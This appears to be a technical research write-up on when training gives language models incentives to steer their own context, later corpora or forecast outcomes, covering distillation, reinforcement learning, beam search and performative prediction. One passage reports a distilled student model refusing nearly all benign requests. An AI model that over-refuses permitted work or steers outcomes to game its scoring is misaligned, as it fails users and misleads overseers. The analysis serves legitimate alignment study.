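To add hidden states to the causal diagram, let $H_t$ be all the hidden states that the model computes on reading $X_t$. Arrows lead into $H_t$ from the parameters $\Theta$, from $X_t$ and from the earlier hidden states. The next prediction, $Q_{t+1}$, depends on $\Theta$ and $H_t$. For any later position $s$, the diagram now contains the path

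$$\Theta \to H_t \to H_s \to Q_{s+1} \to U_{s+1}.$$

This path runs from the decision through a hidden state to a later score, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $H_t$ by the path criterion in *Agent Incentives*. The tokens have arrows to hidden states and scores, but no hidden state or prediction has an arrow to a token. No path from $\Theta$ therefore reaches a token, and the proof that there is no control incentive on the tokens still applies.

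For example, take the text "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites evidence that models start retrieving facts about the tower, such as its location, as soon as they process its name, although the next word is almost certainly "is". If this early retrieval raises the later probability of "Paris" from 0.1 to 0.9 and affects nothing else, the best parameters retrieve the location early.

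To apply the definition of a control incentive, we let the alternative decision be parameters that don't retrieve the location. If we force the hidden state at "Tower" to the value it would have had under those parameters, the loss on "Paris" rises from 0.11 to 2.30, so there is a control incentive on the hidden state. If we instead force the last word to its value under those parameters, it is still "Paris", and the loss stays the same.

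### A shared encoder and two heads

Caspar Oesterheld's comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the source of the earlier example with $z_1$ and $z_2$, describes a model that shows which components face a trade-off. The training data are triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$. An encoder $f$ turns $x$ into an internal representation $y = f(x)$. One head, $g_1$, predicts $z_1$ from $y$. The other, $g_2$, predicts $z_2$ from $y$ and the true $z_1$. The losses are

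$$\ell_1 = \ell\big(z_1,\, g_1(f(x))\big), \qquad \ell_2 = \ell\big(z_2,\, g_2(f(x), z_1)\big).$$

Training adjusts $g_1$ to lower $\ell_1$, $g_2$ to lower $\ell_2$, and $f$ to lower both. Training therefore pushes only $f$ to trade accuracy on $z_1$ for accuracy on $z_2$.

To put numbers on this, suppose that $x$ consists of two independent fair coin flips, $a$ and $b$. $z_1$ matches $a$ in 90% of cases, at random, and $z_2$ always matches $b$. With the best possible heads, the expected losses in bits are:

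| What $f$ passes on | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| Only $b$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.47 |

If $f$ has room for only one bit, it does best by passing $b$ along. This raises the loss on $z_1$ by 0.53 bits but lowers the loss on $z_2$ by a full bit. With room for both bits, there is no trade-off. When another commenter, David Krueger, asked whether a model with infinite capacity would still sacrifice accuracy on the next token, Oesterheld replied that he thought it would not, because the trade-off comes entirely from limited capacity.

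The sacrifice leaves $g_1$ with less information, but it does not bias $g_1$ towards values of $z_1$ that make $z_2$ easy to predict. Because $g_1$ is trained only on $\ell_1$, its best forecast for each value, averaged over the data, still equals that value's frequency. The output of $g_2$ enters only the loss for $g_2$ and cannot change $z_2$.

Oesterheld also considers whether $g_1$ might encode useful information for $g_2$ in its prediction. Let $z_1$ be the $x$-th Fibonacci number and $z_2$ the next one, and suppose that $g_1$ can compute Fibonacci numbers but $g_2$ is too small to. For $x = 10$, the correct $z_1$ is 55. The head $g_1$ could output 55.0000000000034, with the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the last decimals. If $g_2$ received this output, it could add 55 and 34 to get 89. But $g_2$ receives the true 55, so the extra digits only make $g_1$ less accurate. Even if $g_2$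 did receive them, training would remove them, because the loss on $z_2$ does not update $g_1$.

The encoder, by contrast, affects the output of $g_1$ and also receives gradients from $\ell_2$. It lacks an incentive to shape that output only as long as $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$.

In a transformer, the lower layers act roughly like $f$, because later positions use their hidden states. The last layer's output at a position is used only for that position's prediction, like the output of $g_1$. The comparison is inexact because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A change to the weights that improves one prediction may worsen another, but neither prediction changes the training text.

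### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Later losses send gradients to earlier positions, but this does not tell us how much preparation models learn. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. Under pre-caching, the model computes features because they will help with later predictions, even though they are useless for the current one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to help later ones.

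To separate these, Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms $\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$ for $j>i$. Later positions could still read earlier hidden states, but training no longer adjusted the computation that produced those states to reduce later losses. They call this myopic training and use the resulting increase in loss, the myopia gap, to measure pre-caching.

They first tested a task designed to require preparation. At each position $n$, a small transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a random switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

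$$y_n = \begin{cases} x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0,\\[2pt] \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if } z_n = 1. \end{cases}$$

Computing $\sin(10x_n)$ at position $n$ does not help predict $y_n$, but it lets later positions add up stored values instead of computing ten sines at once. The table gives the losses divided by $p$. For comparison, always outputting zero gives a value of 1.26.

| $p$ | Myopic training | Ordinary training |
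|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |

The myopic models did little or no better than always outputting zero. In the ordinary models, a linear regression on the first layer's hidden state could recover $\sin(10x_n)$. These models learned to compute the sine even at $p = 0.01$, where about 90% of the sines are never needed.

On natural language the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, on sequences of 64 tokens:

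| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Immediate predictions only, reading the ordinary model's earlier hidden states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model gets 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from breadcrumbs. The ordinary model also gives up little by doing the preparation itself, since a model that leaves it to a separate network has a loss only 0.02 lower.

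Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. When Wu and colleagues continued training the Pythia language models, the myopia gap grew with model size between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. These models started from checkpoints produced by ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from adapting to a new training method. However, *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes informal experiments that showed the same trend between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

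Wu and colleagues also found pre-caching in arithmetic. They trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of five or ten. The longer padding gives a model more positions at which to prepare the answer. With the longer padding, the ordinary model got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right, while the myopic model got 5% right, down from 39% with the shorter padding.

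Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under ordinary training. Some of the difference may come from their stricter method, which also blocks later losses from adjusting how the model computes keys and values from earlier hidden states, whereas Wu and colleagues allow this. Rofin and colleagues identify another source of features that are useless for the next token. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned at positions where it is useful can also appear where it isn't.

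### Planning and control over the text

More recent work has looked for planning directly in models' internal states. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that planning in the Qwen-3 models increases with size but rarely reaches several tokens ahead, even at 14 billion parameters. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the next line, but *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) did not find this mechanism in open models.

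One of Hanna and Ameisen's examples looks rather like control over the text. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model activates features for "accountant", and these lead it to predict "an" instead of "a". Hanna and Ameisen call this backward planning, because the model works back from a later word to the words that should precede it. When a model writes its own text, backward planning affects which words it writes.

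In training, however, the author has already written "an" because "accountant" was coming. Anticipating "accountant" helps the model predict "an", so this is forethought. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may even weaken the pressure to plan, since the model receives the true "an" as context whether or not it predicted it.

A predictor that steered the text toward easy continuations would give "an" more probability than its frequency in similar contexts justifies. Fewer words can follow "an" than "a", so the next word is probably easier to predict after "an". Training penalizes the excess probability, just as it penalizes a high probability for "Hong" where the text has "Oslo". To detect steering, we would have to compare the model's probabilities with the frequencies of "a" and "an" in similar contexts. Features for "accountant" inside the model are evidence of planning, but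 they do not show whether the model favours easy text. They therefore do not refute the claim that teacher forcing on a fixed text gives no incentive to control it.

A lack of planning would not support the claim either. A system that publishes a single forecast of a share price has no later prediction to prepare for, but it can still gain if its forecast moves the price. Myopic training would not remove this incentive, because it blocks gradients between positions but does not stop the forecast from affecting the price.

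## When the model's own tokens become its context

In free-running mode, a model's predictions become part of the context for later ones, a causal link that teacher forcing removes. Whether training then rewards the model for steering what it predicts depends on where the next target comes from and which part of the gradient the training procedure follows.

### The two-token example with a sampled first token

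In the two-token example, half of the texts begin with A, which makes the second token certain, and half begin with B, which leaves four equally likely options. Suppose training still scores the first forecast against the corpus, but then samples a first token from the model and draws the second token from corpus texts that begin with the sampled one. A model that gives A the probability $a$ now has to continue from B only with probability $1-a$, so its expected loss in bits is

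$$C(a) = -\tfrac12\log_2 a - \tfrac12\log_2(1-a) + 2(1-a).$$

The honest forecast of 0.5 still gives a loss of 2 bits, but it is no longer the best one. The loss is lowest at $a \approx 0.756$, where it is about 1.71 bits. Compared with the honest forecast, the loss is 0.22 bits higher on the first token and 0.51 bits lower on the second.

The corpus still constrains the model here, because half of the first targets are B regardless of what the model samples. Scoring the first forecast on the sampled token too removes this constraint. The expected first loss is then the entropy of the model's own choice, $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$, and the expected total loss is $h(a) + 2(1-a)$, which is zero if the model always chooses A.

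| Forecast for A | Teacher forcing | Sampled token as context | Sampled token as context and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.756 | 2.22 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.74 | 1.94 | 0.67 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

Gradient descent would not always reach that zero. If the forecast for A starts below 0.2, the loss in the last column falls as $a$ falls, and training converges to always generating B, with a loss of 2 bits. The model then predicts its own first token with certainty but predicts the second no better than before.

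With the corpus scoring the first forecast, the causal diagram contains the path

$$Q_1 \to S \to X_2 \to U_2,$$

where $S$ is the sampled token. To apply the definition of a control incentive, let the optimal forecast be 0.756 and the alternative be 0.5. If we force $S$ to the value it would have had under the alternative, the expected loss rises from 1.71 to 2.22 bits, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the sampled token. There is still none on the first token of the corpus text, which no forecast can change.

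### Two terms in the gradient

When the model samples a text $y$ with probability $p_\theta(y)$, the gradient of the expected loss $\sum_y p_\theta(y)L(y,\theta)$ has the same two terms as in the analysis of a fixed corpus. They come from the product rule, because $\theta$ appears in both factors. The direct term is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta L(y,\theta)]$, and the sampling term is $\mathbb{E}[L(y,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)]$. The sampling term is zero on a fixed corpus but usually nonzero in free-running.

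We can divide the sampling term among the tokens. The log-probability of a text is a sum over positions, and at each position the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. Losses that were already settled before the model sampled $y_t$ therefore cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; R_t\Big],$$

where $R_t$ is the sum of the losses that depend on $y_t$, directly or through later text. Training by this term lowers the probability of tokens that lead to high losses, including losses many positions later.

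*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proved a general version for any graph that mixes random and differentiable steps. Each sampled node contributes a term equal to the gradient of its log-probability times the sum of the losses downstream of it. A sampled token therefore has such a term only if a directed path leads from it to some loss. This closely matches the causal-diagram criterion for control incentives, which requires the same path.

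In the two-token example, the sampling term is the derivative of $2(1-a)$, which is −2 bits per unit of $a$. The direct term is zero at the honest forecast and +2 at $a = 0.756$, where the two terms cancel. When the sampled token is also the target, the direct term for the first forecast is zero at every $a$, so all the pressure to choose A comes through sampling.

Many training procedures leave out the sampling term. They sample a text, treat it as fixed (a stop-gradient), and differentiate only the loss on it. This removes the optimization pressure to steer. In the example with a corpus target, the forecast then settles at 0.5 and the loss at 2 bits, although a loss of 1.71 bits is achievable.

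The diagram doesn't show this absence of pressure because it represents a decision-maker that minimizes the full expected loss, and that decision-maker can still affect its loss through $S$. The pressure is absent because of the update rule, not the objective, so any other process that optimizes the same objective can bring it back. For example, an engineer who compared saved models by their free-running loss would prefer one that forecasts 0.756 to one that forecasts 0.5.

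### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to train models on their own tokens in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. At each position, they chose at random whether to give the model the true previous token or one of its own, and used its own more often as training went on. They left out the sampling term, noting that the gradient of later losses could flow back through the sampling decision but leaving that for future work.

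The target in scheduled sampling is always the next corpus token, whatever the model sampled before it. If the model's own token always replaces the first token in our example, the second target is independent of the context. The model then does best by forecasting the overall frequencies of second tokens, at a loss of 2 bits, for a total of 3. Sampling A more often doesn't help, because the corpus text may still have begun with B. So the diagram has a path from the first forecast to the second score, but the model in this example has no incentive to use it.

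Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved the general result for pairs of symbols. If the model's own sample always replaces the earlier symbol, the optimal model ignores that symbol and learns only how frequent each symbol is at each position. If the sample replaces it only some of the time, the optimum lies between that model and the true distribution. This fits the image-captioning results of Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues. Scheduled sampling raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6, but a model that always saw its own samples scored 11.2.

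Partial replacement does let a model benefit from making its context more informative, though not from making the text easier. If the model always sampled A, it could treat every B in its context as genuine, and the sampling term would reward this. In our example, with replacement half of the time, the poor forecasts of the first token would increase the loss by more than the more informative context would reduce it.

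### On-policy distillation

A different form of training on a model's own text, on-policy distillation, is now common. A student model generates a response, and a teacher, usually a larger model, supplies its probabilities for the next token at every point in the response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the aim is to minimize the divergence over whole responses. With $q$ for the student and $p$ for the teacher,

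$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y)] - H(q).$$

The average is taken over the student's own text, so the student can lower it by writing differently. Huszár points out that a model minimizing this average alone would always produce the single most likely text. The entropy term $H(q)$ prevents this by rewarding variety in the student's text.

To see the cancellation, take the corpus distribution of the two-token example as the teacher, and a student that already knows what follows each token:

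$$[\,1 + 2(1-a)\,] - [\,h(a) + 2(1-a)\,] = 1 - h(a).$$

The 2 bits of unpredictability after B appear in both brackets, so they cancel. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero at $a = 0.5$, so the student gains nothing by avoiding B, even though what follows B is hard to predict.

The student's own error doesn't cancel. Suppose that after B the student always writes the same one of the four tokens. Its divergence from the teacher there is 2 bits, so the total becomes $1 - h(a) + 2(1-a)$, and the best forecast for A is now 0.8. The student avoids B because it imitates the teacher badly there. Once it has learned the right continuations, the best forecast returns to 0.5.

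Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, call this a future agreement bias. They show that distillation over whole sequences updates each next-token distribution as if the teacher were

$$\bar p(v) \propto p(v)\,2^{-K(v)},$$

where $K(v)$ is the divergence, in bits, that remains over all later tokens if the student writes $v$. If $K$ is the same for every token, the bias vanishes.

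Agreement can even pull the student towards less predictable text. Strauss and colleagues analyse a binary tree in which every step is A or B and the goal is the path of all A's. The teacher almost always chooses A, but after a first B it chooses A or B with equal probability at every later step. A student that starts with even odds everywhere therefore already matches the teacher perfectly after a first B. For a deep enough tree, a single update makes the student nearly certain to begin with B, though the teacher almost never does. The number of updates needed to recover grows exponentially with the square of the depth. If training leaves out the sampling term, the probability of the correct first step never falls, and the number of updates needed grows only slightly faster than the depth.

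The same bias appeared in a test with real models. Strauss and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests. The student trained over whole sequences ended up refusing nearly all of the benign requests, while students trained token by token moved towards the teacher's rate. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they give the student far fewer places to diverge from the teacher than a helpful answer does.

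An earlier method, *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), had a similar problem. It kept the influence of each token on later scores, and students drifted towards empty responses and repeated phrases that the teacher rated highly. The researchers countered this by normalizing for length and mixing the teacher's choices into the sampling. Ending early is an extreme case of the agreement bias, since a response that has stopped contains no further tokens on which the student and teacher could disagree.

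With several teachers, even a perfectly trained student can keep the preference for agreement. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the exact optimum for a weighted combination of teachers. At that optimum, each token's score is the geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities for it, multiplied by the sum of the same kind of mean over every possible continuation. That sum is 1 if the teachers agree about everything that can follow and less than 1 otherwise, so the student favours openings after which its teachers agree.

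Most current practice avoids this by dropping the sampling term. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) does not backpropagate through the student's sampling, because this makes training stable and computationally efficient. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the method the same way. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* makes the equivalent choice by using a discount factor of zero, so the student optimizes only the immediate next token. The company says a higher discount factor is more mathematically correct but found no improvement from using one.

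*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current implementations work token by token. Its discount factor $\gamma$ connects the two methods. At $\gamma = 0$, each token's update counts only the divergence at that token, and at $\gamma = 1$ it also counts all later divergences. For a response of $T$ tokens, the worst-case bound on the variance of the gradient grows as $T^2$ at $\gamma = 0$ and as $T^4$ at $\gamma = 1$. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the immediate update is unbiased for the local divergence but generally biased for the divergence over whole sequences. This bias arises because the immediate update omits the pressure to steer. Engineers seem to have removed that pressure to reduce noise, so they might well restore it if the noise became manageable.

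Token-by-token training can still produce degenerate text. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a student falls into a repetition loop, and the teacher, given the loop as context, also assigns the repeated tokens high probability. Training then does little to break the loop, but unlike distillation over whole sequences, which can reward the student for entering the loop, it doesn't give that reward.

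### Rewards on whole responses

Reinforcement learning on whole responses cannot drop the sampling term, because there is no other. A response $y$ earns a reward $r(y)$, for instance 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on the parameters except through the text, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log q(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

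Every token shares the credit for the final result. If the model answers correctly more often after writing out a plan, training makes planning more likely, no matter how rarely plans appear in the corpus. This is an instrumental control incentive on the model's own context, and creating it is a large part of the method's purpose.

Training favours text that earns reward, whether or not that text is easy to predict. In the two-token example, if only texts that begin with B earned a reward, training would favour B, even though it is the branch that is harder to predict in the corpus. Training favours predictable text when the reward measures predictability. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) cites methods that reward a model for its own confidence or low entropy. If the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own text, the model can maximize it by writing one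 text with probability 1.

Karan and Du also cite findings that, after reinforcement learning with automatic checks of correctness, models write reasoning that was already very likely under the original model, and their answers become less varied. This is weak evidence of steering towards predictable text, because rewarding correct answers would have the same effect if the original model's correct answers tended to be its likely ones.

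Developers can also combine token-by-token distillation with a reward on the whole response, as Agarwal and colleagues do. In such a mixture, only the reward gives the student an incentive to steer its context.

### Generation and beam search

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* treats teacher-forced training and sampling from a finished model as separate modes, a distinction that matters for incentives. A teacher-forced model that gives A a probability of 0.5 writes A in half of its texts, and the second token is then easy to predict. The model has influenced its context, but nothing in its training favoured A for making the second token easier to predict. Averaged over the model's own texts, the second token is as unpredictable as in the corpus. A later section discusses whether a deployed model might still act as if it had been trained to exploit its influence, which is a question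 about generalization.

The procedure that chooses the tokens can also introduce steering. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. Since it compares the probabilities of whole sequences, it can select an opening because of what follows it.

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6, with the same continuations as before. The text that begins with A has a probability of 0.4, while each of the four that begin with B has a probability of 0.15. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces a text that begins with B. Beam search with a width of two keeps both openings, compares the finished texts and returns the one that begins with A.

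Random sampling can show the same preference. Karan and Du compare two ways of sharpening a model's distribution. Low temperature raises each next-token probability to a power $\alpha$, whereas power sampling raises the probability of the whole text to that power. With $\alpha = 2$, A in our example has weight $0.4^2 = 0.16$ under both methods. B has weight $0.6^2 = 0.36$ under low temperature but only $4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.09$ under power sampling.

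| Procedure | Chance of writing A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.40 |
| Likeliest token at each step | 0 |
| Low temperature, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.31 |
| Power sampling, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.64 |
| Beam search with two texts | 1 |

So power sampling favours tokens with few but likely futures. This can be useful, as in a toy problem from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), where a model assigns probability 0.6 to guessing and 0.4 to planning, but planning leads with high probability to a single, correct answer. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts therefore favours planning. Karan and Du found that their sampler, with no further training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems like those used in the reinforcement learning.

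Even a perfect search doesn't always prefer the opening with the easier continuation, because a text's probability also depends on how likely its opening is. In the example, the search chooses A only if A's probability exceeds 0.2. Below that, the most probable text begins with B.

Beams used in practice are also narrow. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, explain that exact search may choose a surprising token if it makes later tokens more predictable. They note that in one machine translation study, exact search returned an empty translation in more than half of the cases, because ending at once avoids all later surprises. A narrow beam tends to discard surprising openings before reaching the predictable tokens that would make up for them. Meister and colleagues show that it behaves like exact search with an added penalty on surprising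 steps, and it usually gives better translations. The argument that search favours predictable continuations is therefore strongest for wide beams, which machine translation researchers have found to work badly.

Beam search does not change the model's parameters, so the steering comes from the search procedure, and the forecasts it uses can be entirely undistorted. If a network instead ran such a search internally and shifted probability toward the first word of the most likely continuation, teacher-forced training would penalize that shift, whatever computation had produced it. Training does not correct a search applied to the finished model, because there is no corpus word to compare with the search's choice.

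## When predictions influence the data they are scored on

When a model trains on a fixed corpus, no arrow leads from its predictions to the observations that determine its score. That arrow can return in two common ways. A published forecast can change the event it is about, and text written by a deployed model can enter the corpus for a later training round:

$$Q \to X \to U \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Theta_1 \to Y_1 \to D_2 \to U_2.$$

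Here $Q$ is a forecast, $X$ the outcome and $U$ the forecast's score. On the longer path, $\Theta_1$ is the parameters of the deployed model, $Y_1$ the text it writes, $D_2$ the next corpus and $U_2$ the next model's score on that corpus. Whether training rewards the influence depends largely on whether a forecast influences its own score or a deployed model influences its successor's.

### A forecast that changes its own outcome

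Everitt and colleagues represent self-fulfilling prophecies by adding one arrow from the system's answer to the state of the world in their diagram of supervised learning. With this arrow, the system can have a control incentive on the state of the world, as in the earlier case of the forecast that bankrupts a company. But influence doesn't always help the forecaster. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that people who trade on a share-price forecast may make it wrong.

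For a numerical example, suppose a newspaper publishes a probability $q$ that a concert will sell out, and that the publicity changes the actual probability to

$$p = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

We score the forecast by its squared error, which is $(1-q)^2$ if the concert sells out and $q^2$ if it doesn't. The expected error is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. They correspond to the entropy and the divergence in the log loss.

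Only $q = 0.5$ is honest, meaning that it equals the probability that results from publishing it. Its expected error is 0.25. If the newspaper announces that the concert will certainly sell out, the probability rises to 0.8 and the expected error falls to 0.20, with 0.16 from unpredictability and 0.04 from inaccuracy. Announcing that it certainly won't sell out gives the same expected error. In both cases the forecast differs from the resulting probability, and publishing it moves that probability 0.3 away from 0.5.

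The expected error simplifies to $0.25 - 0.2(q-0.5)^2$, so the honest forecast has the highest expected error of all.

The log loss gives a similar result, except that claiming false certainty is no longer worthwhile, because a single miss would make the loss infinite. The best forecasts are about 0.835 and 0.165. At 0.835, the concert sells out with probability 0.70 and the expected loss is 0.665, compared with 0.693 for the honest forecast.

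### Stable and optimal predictors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general theory of predictions that change the distribution of what they predict. In one of its examples, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their central device is a function $D$ that gives the distribution of the data, $D(\theta)$, after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. In causal terms, this is the distribution that results from an intervention that sets the parameters to $\theta$. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A performatively optimal model minimizes this risk:

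$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, when we hold those data fixed and compare it with other models:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

In the concert example, the stable forecast is 0.5 and the optimal forecasts are 0 and 1. On a finished corpus, $D$ is the same for every $\theta$, so the two definitions coincide.

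Weaker influence produces a milder distortion. In one version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability $0.6 + 0.25(q-0.5)$ when the forecast is $q$. The stable forecast is 0.63. The optimal forecast is 0.70, which makes the true probability 0.65.

Perdomo and colleagues also analyse retraining, in which a developer repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data and fits a new model to them. For the concert forecast, each new forecast equals the probability that the previous one produced. Starting at 0.9, it changes as follows:

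| Round | Forecast | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.740 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 0.740 | 0.644 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.644 | 0.586 | 0.246 |
| 4 | 0.586 | 0.552 | 0.249 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The forecast becomes more accurate every round, but its error increases because the event becomes harder to predict. So retraining is not minimizing the error that results from deployment.

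Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. The same is true of the concert forecast whenever the slope of the public's response around 0.5 is between 0.5 and 1.

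Stronger or more abrupt responses can prevent convergence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and the forecast is too high. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 20%, so they no longer get the care and the forecast is too low. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar threshold problem in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely. In the hospital example, a forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected error. It is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care, so these patients still die at the 90% rate.

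Changing the loss function does not solve the problem in general. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studies scoring rules under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. It proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the optimal forecast is almost never honest when forecasts do have influence. For an event with two outcomes, some scoring rules can bring the optimal forecast as close to honesty as we like, but the penalty for an error then varies enormously between probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee near-honesty, so this fix is not available for a language model, which chooses among thousands of tokens.

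### Why retraining does not reward influence

Although the diagram permits an incentive to influence the outcome, retraining moves the forecast towards 0.5 because, as with sampled text, training follows only part of the gradient. At a forecast of 0.9, with the probability held at 0.74, the derivative of the expected error is +0.32, which favours a lower forecast. The forecast's effect on the probability contributes another −0.48, making the total −0.16. A system that followed both terms would therefore raise the forecast, but a training step on recorded outcomes uses only the first.

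Treutlein and Hudson explain in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that whether training omits the forecast's effect on the outcome depends on the learning algorithm. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent on observed outcomes converges to an honest forecast. A policy gradient includes the effect, so it favours the optimal forecast. An algorithm that tries many forecasts, records the average score of each and chooses the best also favours the optimal forecast. It doesn't need to represent the public's response, because the averages already reflect it.

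A forecaster without this optimization pressure can still do harm. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be honest if published, meaning that each would match the resulting probability of a run. Retraining moves a forecast that starts just below 0.6 to 0.1, and one that starts just above 0.6 to 0.9. Whether the bank is likely to survive therefore depends on the initial forecast, although no training step rewards the newspaper for a run.

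The same reasoning applies to the path through a later corpus. Suppose a developer chooses $\Theta_1$ by its loss on an existing corpus $D_1$, deploys the model, collects $D_2$ and then chooses $\Theta_2$ by its loss on $D_2$. The parameters $\Theta_1$ influence $D_2$, but the loss on $D_2$ is not used to choose them. By the time that loss is used to choose $\Theta_2$, $D_2$ already exists. Neither choice has a directed path through $D_2$ to its own utility, so there is no control incentive on $D_2$ for either choice.

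Selecting models by their later results adds the missing utility, as when the company in the earlier example deployed ten models and kept one. Suppose a company runs concert forecasters in many separate cities. One retrains fully every week and settles at 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25. Another has a learning rate close to zero and stays at its initial forecast of 0.9, with an expected error of 0.218. At the end of the year, the company compares their records and copies the second forecaster's settings in every city. The company's choice rewarded influence even though no individual training step did, which is why consequence-invariant training excludes such choices.

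### Population-based training in an early experiment

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect of selection in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if influencing the data would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the learning algorithm can "reveal" a hidden incentive even if the loss function stays the same.

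In the supervised test, a predictor outputs two numbers at every step. Both targets are random with mean zero, so predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error at that step. But if the second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first target has no variance at the next step, so it is perfectly predictable. Moving the second prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes the first target's variance from the expected squared error at the next step.

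Their other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current step's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the learners only on the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

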